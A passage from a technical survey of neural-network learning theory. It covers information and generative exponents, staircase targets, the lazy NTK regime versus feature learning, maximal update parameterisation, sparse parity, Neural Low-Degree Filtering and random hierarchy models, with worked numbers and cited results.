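With n examples instead of a perfect average, Δw also contains random error of length proportional to √(d/n), so its direction is reliable only when n is at least comparable to d. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) studies this case with the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units all growing in proportion. It proves that the first step moves all units along nearly the same direction, by amounts proportional to their output weights v, and that this direction aligns with the linear part of the target.

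Ba and colleagues then retrained the output layer on fresh data to see how useful the new features were. After a small step, the features were better than random ones, but the network still could not beat the best linear model on the raw inputs. After a step √N times larger, where N is the number of hidden units, it could beat that model for some targets. The weights must move in the right direction, and far enough for the nonlinearity to matter.

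### The information exponent

When the average slope of g is zero, what remains of the signal comes from the small overlap m = w·u that a random w happens to have. If w has length 1, this overlap is typically about 1/√d. Its effect depends on the shape of g, which we can write as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first three are

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z

For the Hermite polynomials, the average of Heⱼ(w·x)·Heₖ(u·x) is zero when j and k differ and k!·mᵏ when they are equal, where m = w·u. The loss therefore contains one term in mᵏ for each polynomial in g, and that term pulls w towards u with a strength proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. With 10,000 inputs, m starts near 0.01, so the first three polynomials pull with relative strengths of about 1, 0.01 and 0.0001.

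Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, call the lowest k ≥ 1 that occurs in g its information exponent. They studied one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from one new example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, give a short derivation of the result. The gradient from a single example has a squared length of about d, nearly all of it noise. With the best step size, the overlap m grows by about m²ᵏ⁻³/d per example. Adding up this growth from m = 1/√d to m ≈ 1 gives the number of examples needed, apart from constants and some logarithmic factors.

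| Information exponent | Examples of g | Training examples needed | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU, z³ | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z², \|z\| | d log d | 7,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 1 billion |

Subtracting just 3z from the target z³ removes its linear part and raises the requirement from d to d².

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that, for exponents of 2 or more, almost all the data goes into the search for a noticeable overlap. After that, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to finish, whatever the exponent. In their simulations with 3,000 inputs, they used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z when starting from random weights. When they started with an overlap of 0.5, 1.5 million examples were enough for either target. The loss hardly falls during the search, so someone watching only the loss could conclude that the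 network was learning nothing.

These proofs assume a single unit that already has the right function g, and an algorithm that rescales the unit's weight vector to length 1 after every step. The rescaling does not seem to be essential. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that ordinary SGD without it also needs about dᵏ⁻¹ steps, or d when k = 1.

### Using the same data twice

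The barrier depends on the training procedure as well as the target. Damian and colleagues lowered it for one-pass training by replacing the loss at w with its average over nearby weight vectors, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise. For k of 3 or more, this reduces the number of examples needed from dᵏ⁻¹ to dᵏᐟ². Any method that uses labels only by correlating them with functions of the input would need an impractical number of steps to do substantially better.

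Reusing data avoids even that limit. After the first step, w contains a small multiple of yᵢxᵢ for every example i in the batch, so when training returns to example i, w·xᵢ contains a multiple of yᵢ|xᵢ|². Since |xᵢ|² is about d, this term is substantial if the batch has around d examples. The slope σ′(w·xᵢ) now depends on the label, so the second step weights each input by a nonlinear function F of its label instead of the label itself. This step points towards u if F(y) is linearly correlated with u·x, even if y is not.

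For y = z³ − 3z, cubing the label makes it correlate with z, since E[y³z] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324, whereas squaring it gives E[y²z] = 0. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) tested this target with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. Two steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with u, while steps on fresh batches gave none. This method fails for even functions such as z⁴ − 6z² + 3, because z and −z have the same label, so F(y)·z averages to zero for every F.

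The generative exponent takes such transformations into account. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) describes it as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce, and shows that the number of examples SGD needs on a two-layer network can depend on it instead of on the original exponent. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) derives a similar effect for training that uses one example at a time and repeats examples. For polynomials the generative exponent is at most 2, so a number of examples close to d is enough. Far fewer would not be enough, because u itself consists of d unknown numbers.

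Reuse doesn't guarantee this improvement. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that it depends on the learning rate and other settings, and that the information exponent governs training again if these are chosen badly. Reuse can also help in ways other than transforming the labels. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studies targets based on z², for which no label transformation lowers the exponent below 2, and finds that training on the full dataset at every step still needs fewer examples than one-pass SGD.

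One-pass results remain relevant to practice because large language models often train in a single pass with large batches, as Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) note in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*. But the barrier isn't a property of neural networks themselves, and "hard to learn" in this literature always means hard to learn by a particular training method.

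### How one feature helps to form the next

In a multi-index model, the label depends on several directions instead of one. The order in which a network finds them can matter a great deal, as Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, show with two functions of the same four variables. All d inputs are +1 or −1, and the network does not know which four matter:

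- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄
- x₁x₂x₃x₄

One-pass training learns the first in about d steps but needs about d³ for the second, although the first looks more complicated. (A kernel method needs at least about d⁴ examples for either.)

The difference comes from the gradient. The term x₁ correlates with the label directly, so the first steps give some hidden units a large weight on x₁. If a ReLU unit's weight on x₁ is positive and much larger than its other weights, the unit is active when x₁ = 1 and inactive when x₁ = −1, so its slope is ½ + ½x₁. The signal for its weight on x₂ is the average product of the remaining error, the slope and x₂. The error contains x₁x₂, which contributes x₁x₂ · ½x₁ · x₂ = ½ to this average, because x₁² = x₂² = 1. Before the weight on x₁ grew, the slope was almost unrelated to x₁, and the signal was only about 1/√d. Once x₂ has a large weight, the same thing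 happens with x₃ and then x₄. Theorists call such a target a staircase.

The second function has no single-input term for training to learn first. To detect x₁, a unit's slope would have to correlate with x₂x₃x₄, and for random weights this correlation is about 1/d^1.5 with d inputs, or 0.001 with 100 inputs.

Abbe and colleagues measure the difficulty of a target by its leap, which is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms add one, two and four new variables, so the leap is 4. The product of two signs has a leap of 2. With Gaussian inputs, powers count too, so Heₖ of a single variable has a leap of k, the same as its information exponent. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass training takes about d^(leap − 1) steps, and never fewer than about d.

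An extra term in the label can therefore make a task much easier. A product of eight variables has a leap of 8 and should take about d⁷ steps. If we add the product of the first four variables to the label, the leap falls to 4 and the number of steps falls to about d³. With d = 100 inputs, that is about a million steps instead of 100 trillion.

The conjecture is well supported but only partly proved. The proof covers two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a restricted class of targets, and it assumes the layers are trained one after the other with modified gradient steps. In an experiment closer to ordinary training, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers of a network with 300 hidden units at once. The target had 100 inputs and four terms, which added one, four, four and five variables. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next term, much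 as it does when a deep linear network learns its modes.

Dandi and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for large batches and Gaussian inputs. One large step on about d examples can learn only a single direction, but later steps on fresh batches add directions linked to those already found. For z₁ + z₁z₂, the network finds z₁ and then z₂, but for z₁ + z₂z₃ it stops after z₁, because finding z₁ doesn't help it detect the other two. Finding z₂ and z₃ takes a batch of at least about d² examples.

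Data reuse also weakens these barriers. In their paper on reused batches, Dandi and colleagues showed that about d examples are enough to pick up the directions of many targets, regardless of the leap. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could reduce the number of examples only to about d^(leap/2). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, proved that a two-layer network can learn the complete function from only slightly more than d examples, with an error that vanishes as d grows.

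Their proof relies on the kind of competition that occurs in deep linear networks. While the weights are small, each step multiplies a unit's weight vector by nearly the same matrix, so every direction grows at its own exponential rate. Relevant directions all grow faster than noise, but some grow faster than others. If one doubles at each step while another grows by 50%, the first is about 18 times as large after ten steps. Stopping the hidden layer's training too early leaves too much noise, and stopping too late leaves only the strongest direction, so Zhang and colleagues stop in between and then train the output layer. Their result doesn't cover targets with a staircase that remains after transforming the labels, and they say it is unclear how to extend the result to those targets.

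### Evidence from ordinary networks

The order of learning is the prediction with the most support outside these models. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which nonlinear networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones. One of these studies, also discussed in the 2023 paper by Dandi and colleagues, found that networks first fit roughly the best linear classifier and add complexity later. That agrees with both settings, since linear correlations give the strongest signal at the start.

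There is also some direct evidence that early training selects directions by their correlation with the labels. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) replaced gradient descent with a procedure that computes such directions explicitly, and used it to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles. With little data, and when gradient descent had run for only a few steps, the procedure was more accurate than networks trained one layer at a time. The directions it chose also aligned with those that gradient descent found early on. This supports the mechanism for the early phase, but is weaker evidence about features that form later.

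The sample counts are much harder to apply to real data. Their derivations assume inputs without structure, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. Computing an information exponent or a leap also requires a formula for the labels, and nobody has a formula for whether a photograph contains a cat. The theory can explain why a network might make no visible progress for a long time and then improve suddenly, but an engineer cannot use it to calculate how many photographs the network will need.

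## When does a network learn no features?

A network can also train successfully without learning any features. If tiny changes to the weights are enough to correct the outputs, the hidden layers barely change, and the network behaves like a linear model on the features computed by its random initial weights. Whether a network ends up in this "lazy regime" depends mostly on the scale of its output and how that scale changes with width, both of which engineers set, often without knowing it.

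### The linear model inside a network

For small changes in the weights, a network's output changes by the slope times the change:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σₚ gₚ(x)·(θₚ − θ₀ₚ)

Here θ₀ is the list of initial weights and gₚ(x) is the slope of the output with respect to weight p at the start of training. The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the slopes gₚ(x). These slopes depend on the architecture and the random initial weights, so they are determined before training uses any labels.

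In a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ vⱼReLU(wⱼ·x), the slope for an output weight vⱼ is the activation of unit j. The slopes for the hidden weights wⱼ are the input variables multiplied by vⱼ if unit j is active, and zero otherwise. With 100 inputs and 1,000 units, the linear model has 101,000 features, one for each weight.

The kernel for these features is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) from the first section:

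K(x, x′) = Σₚ gₚ(x)gₚ(x′)

One step of gradient descent on half the squared error changes weight p by −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)gₚ(xᵢ). When we multiply this by gₚ(x) and add up over all weights, we get the change in the output at x:

Δf(x) = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The error on each training example therefore changes the output at x in proportion to the similarity between x and that example. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler derived this description in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It holds for any network trained in small steps, but K normally changes as the weights move. In the lazy regime K stays constant, so we can predict the outputs without tracking the individual weights. If the outputs start at zero, training converges to ordinary kernel regression with K.

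### How output scale decides the regime

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any model trained by gradient descent, not just a neural network, becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and we multiply that output by a large enough number α.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Its output is f = α(a² − b²)/2, both weights start at 1, and the correct output is 1. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps the product ab equal to 1, so the final weights are those that satisfy both ab = 1 and f = 1.

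| Scale α | Final a | Final b | Change in the NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.48 | 0.22 | grows about 10-fold |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.64 | grows by 41% |
| 30 | 1.02 | 0.98 | grows by 0.06% |

All three models end with the correct output. At α = 30 the weights barely have to move, so the slopes at the end are nearly the same as at the start. Chizat and colleagues proved that, in general, over a fixed training time, the distance the weights travel and the gap between the model's output and that of its linear approximation both shrink at least as fast as 1/α.

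Simon and colleagues show the same contrast in a small network. They trained a "student" with 200 ReLU units to imitate a "teacher" with three, using two-dimensional inputs. With an output scale of 0.1, the student's weight vectors grew substantially and gathered around the directions of the teacher's three units. With a scale of 30, the student's weight vectors hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

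The experiment follows an earlier one by Chizat and colleagues, who used 20 units and varied the size of the initial weights instead. They also measured the error on new data, using 100 inputs, 50 units and 1,000 training examples. This error rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation.

### Why very wide networks become lazy

Widening a network in the usual way has an effect similar to multiplying its output by 30. The usual rule gives weights a typical initial size of 1/√n, where n is the number of units feeding into the next layer. Each unit in that layer sums n terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so the total stays around 1 at any width.

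The changes during training add up instead of cancelling, because gradient descent moves every unit in the direction that reduces the loss. If each activation shifts by 1/√n and each output weight is about 1/√n, the output changes by about n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. With 10,000 units, each activation needs to shift by only 0.01 to produce that change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the width goes to infinity, the NTK stops depending on the random draw of the weights and stays constant during training.

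For one hidden ReLU layer and inputs of length 1, the limiting kernel depends only on the angle φ between the two inputs:

K = [sin φ + 2(π − φ)cos φ] / 2π

The formula gives 1 for identical inputs, 0.16 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. It contains no labels and treats all input variables alike, so it can't reflect which variables matter for the task.

Shrinking the output weights further, to about 1/n, leads to the rich regime. A shift of 0.01 in each of 10,000 activations then changes the output by only 0.01. To change the output by 1, each activation has to move by about 1, which requires a learning rate that grows with the width. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) considered every rule that scales the initial weights and learning rates by powers of the width. Excluding rules under which training diverges or the output never changes,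 they proved that an infinitely wide network either changes its hidden activations or follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

The proof assumes a fixed number of training steps and either tanh or a smoothed ReLU, and it applies only to the limit. A network of ordinary width with the usual initial weights can learn features, and the two-weight model shows that finite models can fall anywhere between the extremes.

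### Maximal update parameterisation

The same analysis led Yang and Hu to a practical recipe, maximal update parameterisation (μP). It scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that training changes every layer's activations by about the same amount at any width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives the rules for a network with two hidden layers of n units, trained by stochastic gradient descent:

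| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance, usual | 1/(number of inputs) | 1/n | 1/n |
| Initial variance, μP | 1/(number of inputs) | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Learning rate, usual | η | η | η |
| Learning rate, μP | ηn | η | η/n |

Under the usual rules, a single training step adds a term to the output that grows in proportion to the width n, because the step changes the output weights by a small multiple of the activations they multiply. Lowering the learning rate for all layers in proportion to 1/n prevents this, but makes the network lazy in the infinite-width limit. μP keeps the output from growing with n while still letting the hidden layers learn features.

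The recipe also reduces the compute needed to tune large models. In experiments on small photographs, the best learning rate under the usual rules changed about tenfold as the width rose from 256 to 8,192. Under μP, the best rate for a width of 128 was still best at 8,192. *Tensor Programs V* reports tuning a language model with 40 million parameters and copying the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining.

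μP models also outperformed usual ones of the same width even when the usual ones had their own tuned learning rate. That is evidence that wide networks lose something when they approach the lazy limit. However, Simon and colleagues point out that the theory describes infinite width, while real widths are far smaller than the datasets, so it doesn't fully explain why copying settings works this well.

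### What fixed features cost

Sparse parity is a standard task for measuring how much a network loses by learning no features. The inputs are d variables, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, but the learner is not given which k. With d = 50 and k = 4, an engineer designing features by hand would have to include all 230,300 possible four-way products to be sure of including the right one.

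No kernel can avoid this cost. After training on n examples, a kernel method can only output weighted sums of the n functions K(x, x₁) to K(x, xₙ), and the labels have no influence on what those functions are. The 230,300 products are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a mean square of 1. A set of n functions can therefore capture, on average, at most n/230,300 of a product. Averaged over all choices of the four variables, this means

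mean squared error ≥ 1 − n/230,300

With 23,030 examples, the average error is at least 0.9, compared with 1 for always answering zero. Reducing it to 0.5 takes at least 115,150 examples. A kernel could do better on a particular product, but only if its designer had guessed the right variables. The same argument applies to the number of features, so a lazy network with fewer than 115,150 weights cannot reach an average error of 0.5, however much data it is trained on.

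A network that learns features has less to find, because the product of four signs depends only on their sum. The product is +1 when the sum is 4, 0 or −4, and −1 when it is 2 or −2. A few hidden units pointing along x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ are therefore enough to compute it, though finding that direction is the difficult part.

The previous section gave Abbe and colleagues' counts for this task, which were about d³ examples for a network and at least about d⁴ for a kernel. These counts leave out constants, so they don't give exact numbers for d = 50. If d doubles to 100, the kernel's list grows 17-fold to 3.9 million, while the number of examples the network needs grows about 8-fold.

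For an isolated product, then, learning features reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about d, but the task remains hard. Transforming the labels, which lowered the requirement for z³ − 3z, doesn't help here because the labels are always +1 or −1, so any function of them only rescales and shifts them. The gap between the network and the kernel is much larger for the staircase version of the task, where the network needs only about d examples and the kernel still needs about d⁴.

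For photographs, Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary networks with linearised ones on CIFAR-10, using widened versions of two standard architectures.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Fixed features account for only part of these gaps of 28 and 34 percentage points. The linearised networks also failed to fit even their training data, because some of their modes converge extremely slowly. Other methods with fixed features did much better. Random features reached 84.2%, and a wavelet scattering transform that also handles rotations reached 82.3%. Learned features beat these methods by roughly 5 to 9 points. The results are still strong evidence that the success of these architectures does not come from their NTK.

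Yang and Hu proved that in the lazy limit, pretraining a network before transferring it to a new task is no better than starting from random weights. They illustrated this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the text around it. The positions of American cities and states were essentially random in the NTK limit but separated into groups in the feature-learning limit.

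### What the NTK predicts well

The NTK is still valuable because theorists can calculate so much with it. When K is constant, training splits into independent modes, and the error in each shrinks as e^(−λt), where the eigenvalue λ measures the strength of the kernel's response to that mode. At t = 5, a mode with λ = 1 has less than 1% of its error left, while one with λ = 0.01 still has 95%. Jacot and colleagues suggest this as a reason to stop training early, since the slow modes may contain mostly noise. In the deep linear networks of the previous section, a mode's speed depends instead on its correlation with the labels.

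*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that theorists can study generalisation in sufficiently wide networks through the corresponding kernel method, whose training problem is convex. Simon and colleagues describe formulas that accurately predict a linearised network's average test error on any target, given the structure of the inputs. Linearised models also reproduce double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as models grow, and scaling laws, in which error falls regularly with more data. However, they often greatly overestimate how much data ordinary networks need to learn.

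Fine-tuning a language model, which means training an already trained model further on a narrower task, may be close to lazy. Simon and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that it happens in a nearly linear regime. This is compatible with the failures above because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so the slopes that act as fixed features already reflect a large amount of text. But the kernel is useful only because an earlier, rich phase of training produced those weights, and the NTK at random initial weights cannot describe that phase.

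### When learned features generalise better

Features that adapt to the training data can also adapt to its noise. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, worked out when adaptation helps in a very simple case. They trained an infinitely wide deep linear network for one gradient step. They then compared ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights, on one layer's representation before and after the step.

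In layer ℓ, the step adds a term to the kernel that makes two inputs more similar if both point along the direction that correlates with the training labels. The term's strength is proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, which is 1 in the first layer and 385 in the tenth. For a given penalty, the learned features scale up all predictions by the same factor, which undoes part of the penalty's shrinkage of predictions towards zero. This makes the average prediction more accurate but also amplifies noise.

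Which effect wins depends on the data. In the analysis, inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + γ. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ², and ρ measures how well the function's direction aligns with the special one. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that learned features beat even the best-tuned fixed ones if

(1 + γψ)² / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²] < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³]

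where ψ is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. With one example for every five inputs, the condition gives these ranges:

| Extra variance γ | Range of ρ²/σ² in which learned features win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 to 1.69 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.07 to 1.79 |

Learned features may also outperform fixed ones outside these ranges, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If γ or ρ is zero, they never beat well-tuned fixed features, because the data have no special direction, or have one that is irrelevant to the labels, and the step has nothing useful to amplify. This result is specific to linear networks. Ba and colleagues found that one large step can help a nonlinear network even when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

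Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, aim at a wider range of networks and accept rougher answers. They start from the probability p that a network with random weights already matches the target closely. This is usually minuscule, and the training data have to make up for it. In their Bayesian model of training, which stands in for long training with noise, the number of examples must be at least about

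−(2κ/k) ln p

where κ sets how much error the model tolerates and k is the average squared error of random networks. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and κ equals k, that is about 460 examples.

To estimate p, Rubin and colleagues compare ways a random network could match the target by luck. All units might stay generic while the output weights happen to combine them correctly, which involves no feature learning. Many units might align slightly with a useful feature, or a few might align with it completely. The most likely of these patterns determines the number of examples needed, and they expect training to produce it. They repeat the comparison for different widths and input sizes to predict where one pattern replaces another.

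Tests of the method covered two- and three-layer networks, convolutional networks and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions). The method predicts how the required number of examples grows with the size of the problem, but not the number itself. Several of its steps are heuristic, including the rules for how a feature in one layer affects the next.

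## What do more layers add?

Most of the theory so far concerns networks with one hidden layer. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, by Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), notes that most theoretical results cover at most two or three layers or assume inputs without structure, while practical networks often have dozens of layers. More layers let a network build features out of other features. This can turn one very hard learning problem into several easier ones, but apparently only when each intermediate feature affects the labels in a way that training can detect.

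### Representing a function and learning it

For some functions, a deeper network needs far fewer units. The function t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so its graph there has two straight pieces. Applying t to its own output gives two peaks and four pieces, and each further application doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two units each therefore produce 1,024 pieces. In a network with a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so the same function needs at least 1,023 units.

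Theorists call such results depth separations. Like the worked solutions in the first section, they don't show that gradient descent would find the right weights. In recent work on depth, researchers including Dandi and colleagues instead study how many examples a deep network needs.

### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Neural Low-Degree Filtering (Neural LoFi), the 2026 procedure mentioned in an earlier section, picks out directions like those of early gradient descent. It builds a deep network one layer at a time, and each step is simple enough to analyze.

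The idea comes from the earlier formula for the first gradient step on a hidden unit's weights w. In a deeper network, z, the representation from the layer below, takes the place of the input x:

Δw = ηa·E[y σ′(w·z) z]

where a is the unit's effect on the output through all later layers. If w is small, the slope σ′(w·z) is roughly c₀ + c₁(w·z), with constants c₀ and c₁ that depend on the nonlinearity. Then

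Δw ≈ ηa(c₀u + c₁Cw), with u = E[y z] and C = E[y z zᵀ]

The vector u contains each feature's linear correlation with the label. The matrix C contains the average of y·zᵢ·zⱼ for every pair of features. Because each step multiplies w by nearly the same matrix, the components of w along eigenvectors of C with large eigenvalues change fastest. The factor a is positive for some units and negative for others, so strongly negative eigenvalues matter as much as strongly positive ones.

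Neural LoFi carries out this selection directly:

1. Compute u and C from the current representation, starting with the raw input.
2. Keep the direction u and the k eigenvectors of C with the largest absolute eigenvalues, and discard everything else.
3. Pass the remaining k + 1 numbers through many nonlinear units with random weights. Their activations are the next representation.
4. Repeat for each layer, then fit a linear model to the last representation.

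Only steps 2 and 4 use the labels to set weights. The random units in step 3, which Dandi and colleagues call the lift, compute nonlinear combinations of the selected features for the next layer to search through.

### The product of two signs again

For the label y = x₁x₂ from the first section, u is zero because neither input correlates with the label. The diagonal entries of C are also zero, since y·x₁² = x₁x₂ averages to zero. The off-diagonal entries are 1, since y·x₁x₂ = (x₁x₂)² = 1. Multiplying C by (1, 1) returns (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) returns (−1, 1), so these vectors are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and −1. They correspond to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the directions that the hand-built network used.

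With two inputs, keeping two directions discards nothing. The filter helps when we add 98 irrelevant inputs. C then has 98 eigenvalues of zero, and the filter reduces the 100 inputs to the two directions that matter.

The procedure fails on an isolated product of four signs. Multiplying the label by any two inputs still leaves a product of at least two signs, which averages to zero, so C and u contain only zeros. With real data, the filter would select random noise.

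### Which features emerge, and when

Each candidate feature is a weighted sum of the current activations, φ(x) = v·z(x), where v has length 1. The leading eigenvector is the v that maximises

|E[y φ(x)²]|

Dandi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between relevance and complexity. A feature is relevant if its square correlates with the label. It is complex if the current representation expresses it only weakly, so that a weight vector of length 1 yields a small φ. Suppose the squares of two activations correlate equally well with the label, but one activation varies ten times as much as the other. The one that varies more scores 100 times higher, so the filter picks it first.

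The feature must also stand out from chance correlations. In the example with 100 inputs, the true eigenvalues are 1 and −1. When the number of examples n is much larger than the number of inputs d, noise produces eigenvalues of up to about 2√(d/n). With 10,000 examples, this bound is about 0.2, so the useful directions are easy to see. With 100 examples, the noise eigenvalues exceed 2 and hide the useful directions.

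For a general representation, the noise level is roughly

τ ≈ r√(D/n)

Here r is the typical size of the competing features, and D, the effective dimension, counts the directions that still compete after the filter has removed the features it has already found. A feature emerges when its correlation with the label is well above τ, so features become learnable one at a time as n grows.

### From a hard problem to two easier ones

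Dandi and colleagues studied a target function with a hidden intermediate layer. With d = 100 inputs, it has ten hidden features, h₁ to h₁₀, each a quadratic function of the inputs. Another quadratic function combines the ten features, and the label is a nonlinear function of the result (tanh in the simulations).

As a function of the inputs, this label has lowest-degree terms of degree four. A fixed kernel has to learn the whole function at once, and there are about 4.4 million possible fourth-degree terms. It needs on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million here, before it does better than guessing.

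Neural LoFi can search for the hidden features first, because their squares correlate with the label. With 100 inputs there are only 5,050 quadratic terms, and finding the ten useful combinations takes somewhat more than 5,050 × 10 = 50,500 examples, ignoring constants. The procedure then has to learn only a quadratic function of ten variables, which has 55 terms. In general, with d inputs and √d hidden features, it needs on the order of d^2.5 examples. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error fell at about this number of examples, as the procedure began to recover the hidden features.

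Dandi and colleagues call the underlying condition low-degree compositionality. The target can be a complicated function of the input, as long as a simple statistic of each representation is enough to determine what the next layer should learn. A staircase target meets a similar condition, but the product of four signs on its own does not.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Slides from a 2026 talk by Dandi and colleagues give the errors of a three-layer, fully connected version on the task mentioned earlier, sorting CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles:

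| Training images | Neural LoFi error |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14.2% |
| 10,000 | 13.2% |
| 20,000 | 12.6% |
| 50,000 | 12.0% |

Always answering "animal" would give an error of 40%. The figures are slightly optimistic, because each is the lowest test error over many choices of how many features to keep. Neural LoFi consistently beat networks with random, untrained layers. Keeping the most features was not always best, and the best number tended to grow with the amount of data, as the noise criterion predicts.

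Neural LoFi's early advantage over gradient descent, described earlier, did not last. Dandi and colleagues compared the two on 100 to 50,000 images and up to 1,000 training steps, and report that gradient descent did better as its training budget grew. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 images lowered Neural LoFi's error by only 2.2 points. Much of a network's gain from more data must therefore come from something Neural LoFi lacks.

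In a four-layer network trained one layer at a time, each layer's strongest directions moved towards the Neural LoFi features while that layer was training. In another comparison, the early overlap with these features levelled off or fell later in training, which suggests that ordinary training goes on to learn other features.

The emergence criterion did fairly well on real images. Dandi and colleagues used all 60,000 images to compute reference features and predict how many images each feature would need. When they reran the procedure on random subsets, the features appeared in roughly the predicted order and at roughly the predicted subset sizes, though the researchers describe the thresholds as qualitative rather than tight. Part of the agreement is automatic, because the subsets come from the same images and must reproduce the reference features as they approach the full set.

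### What the derivation assumes

The link to gradient descent depends on a theorem with strong assumptions. The initial weights must be tiny, and each layer's must be far smaller than those of the layer below. Training must adjust one layer at a time, with the others fixed. The nonlinearity must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU units used in the CIFAR-10 experiments. It must also have nonzero curvature at zero. Otherwise c₁ is zero and C drops out of the equation, as happens with tanh.

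The theorem covers only a short period, during which the term with C changes the weights by a small fraction of their size, too little to single out the leading eigenvectors. Dandi and colleagues hypothesize that in deep learning this initial tendency continues until the selection is complete.

Another argument for stopping at pairs of features doesn't assume tiny weights. In high dimensions, a random unit overlaps very little with any particular product of three or more features, so such products contribute little to the average gradient. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the labels and higher-degree terms fell clearly with degree, in the raw input and in every Neural LoFi layer. The procedure still doesn't let later layers correct earlier ones, which happens constantly when all layers train together.

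### The random hierarchy model

Unlike Neural LoFi, which simplifies the training, *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) keeps ordinary training and simplifies the data. Its random hierarchy model is a grammar that generates an input from its label in L stages. The first stage replaces the label with a group of s symbols, and each later stage replaces every symbol with a group of s lower-level symbols. Every symbol has m alternative groups that mean the same thing, called synonyms. The rules are drawn at random in advance, and no group can stand for two different symbols.

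With s = 2 and L = 3, each input has eight symbols. If there are eight classes, eight symbols at each level and eight synonyms for each symbol, the grammar can generate 8⁸ inputs, or about 17 million.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on many such grammars, using maximal update parameterisation so that even wide layers would learn features. The number of examples needed was close to

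n = (number of classes) × mᴸ

For the grammar above, that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples out of 17 million. In the experiment with two-level grammars, networks with one hidden layer needed a substantial, fixed share of all possible inputs. Ren, Dandi and colleagues describe the general contrast, mᴸ against m^(sᴸ), as a conjecture based on simulations and heuristic arguments. Depth alone is not enough, because deep networks in the lazy regime also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the grammar.

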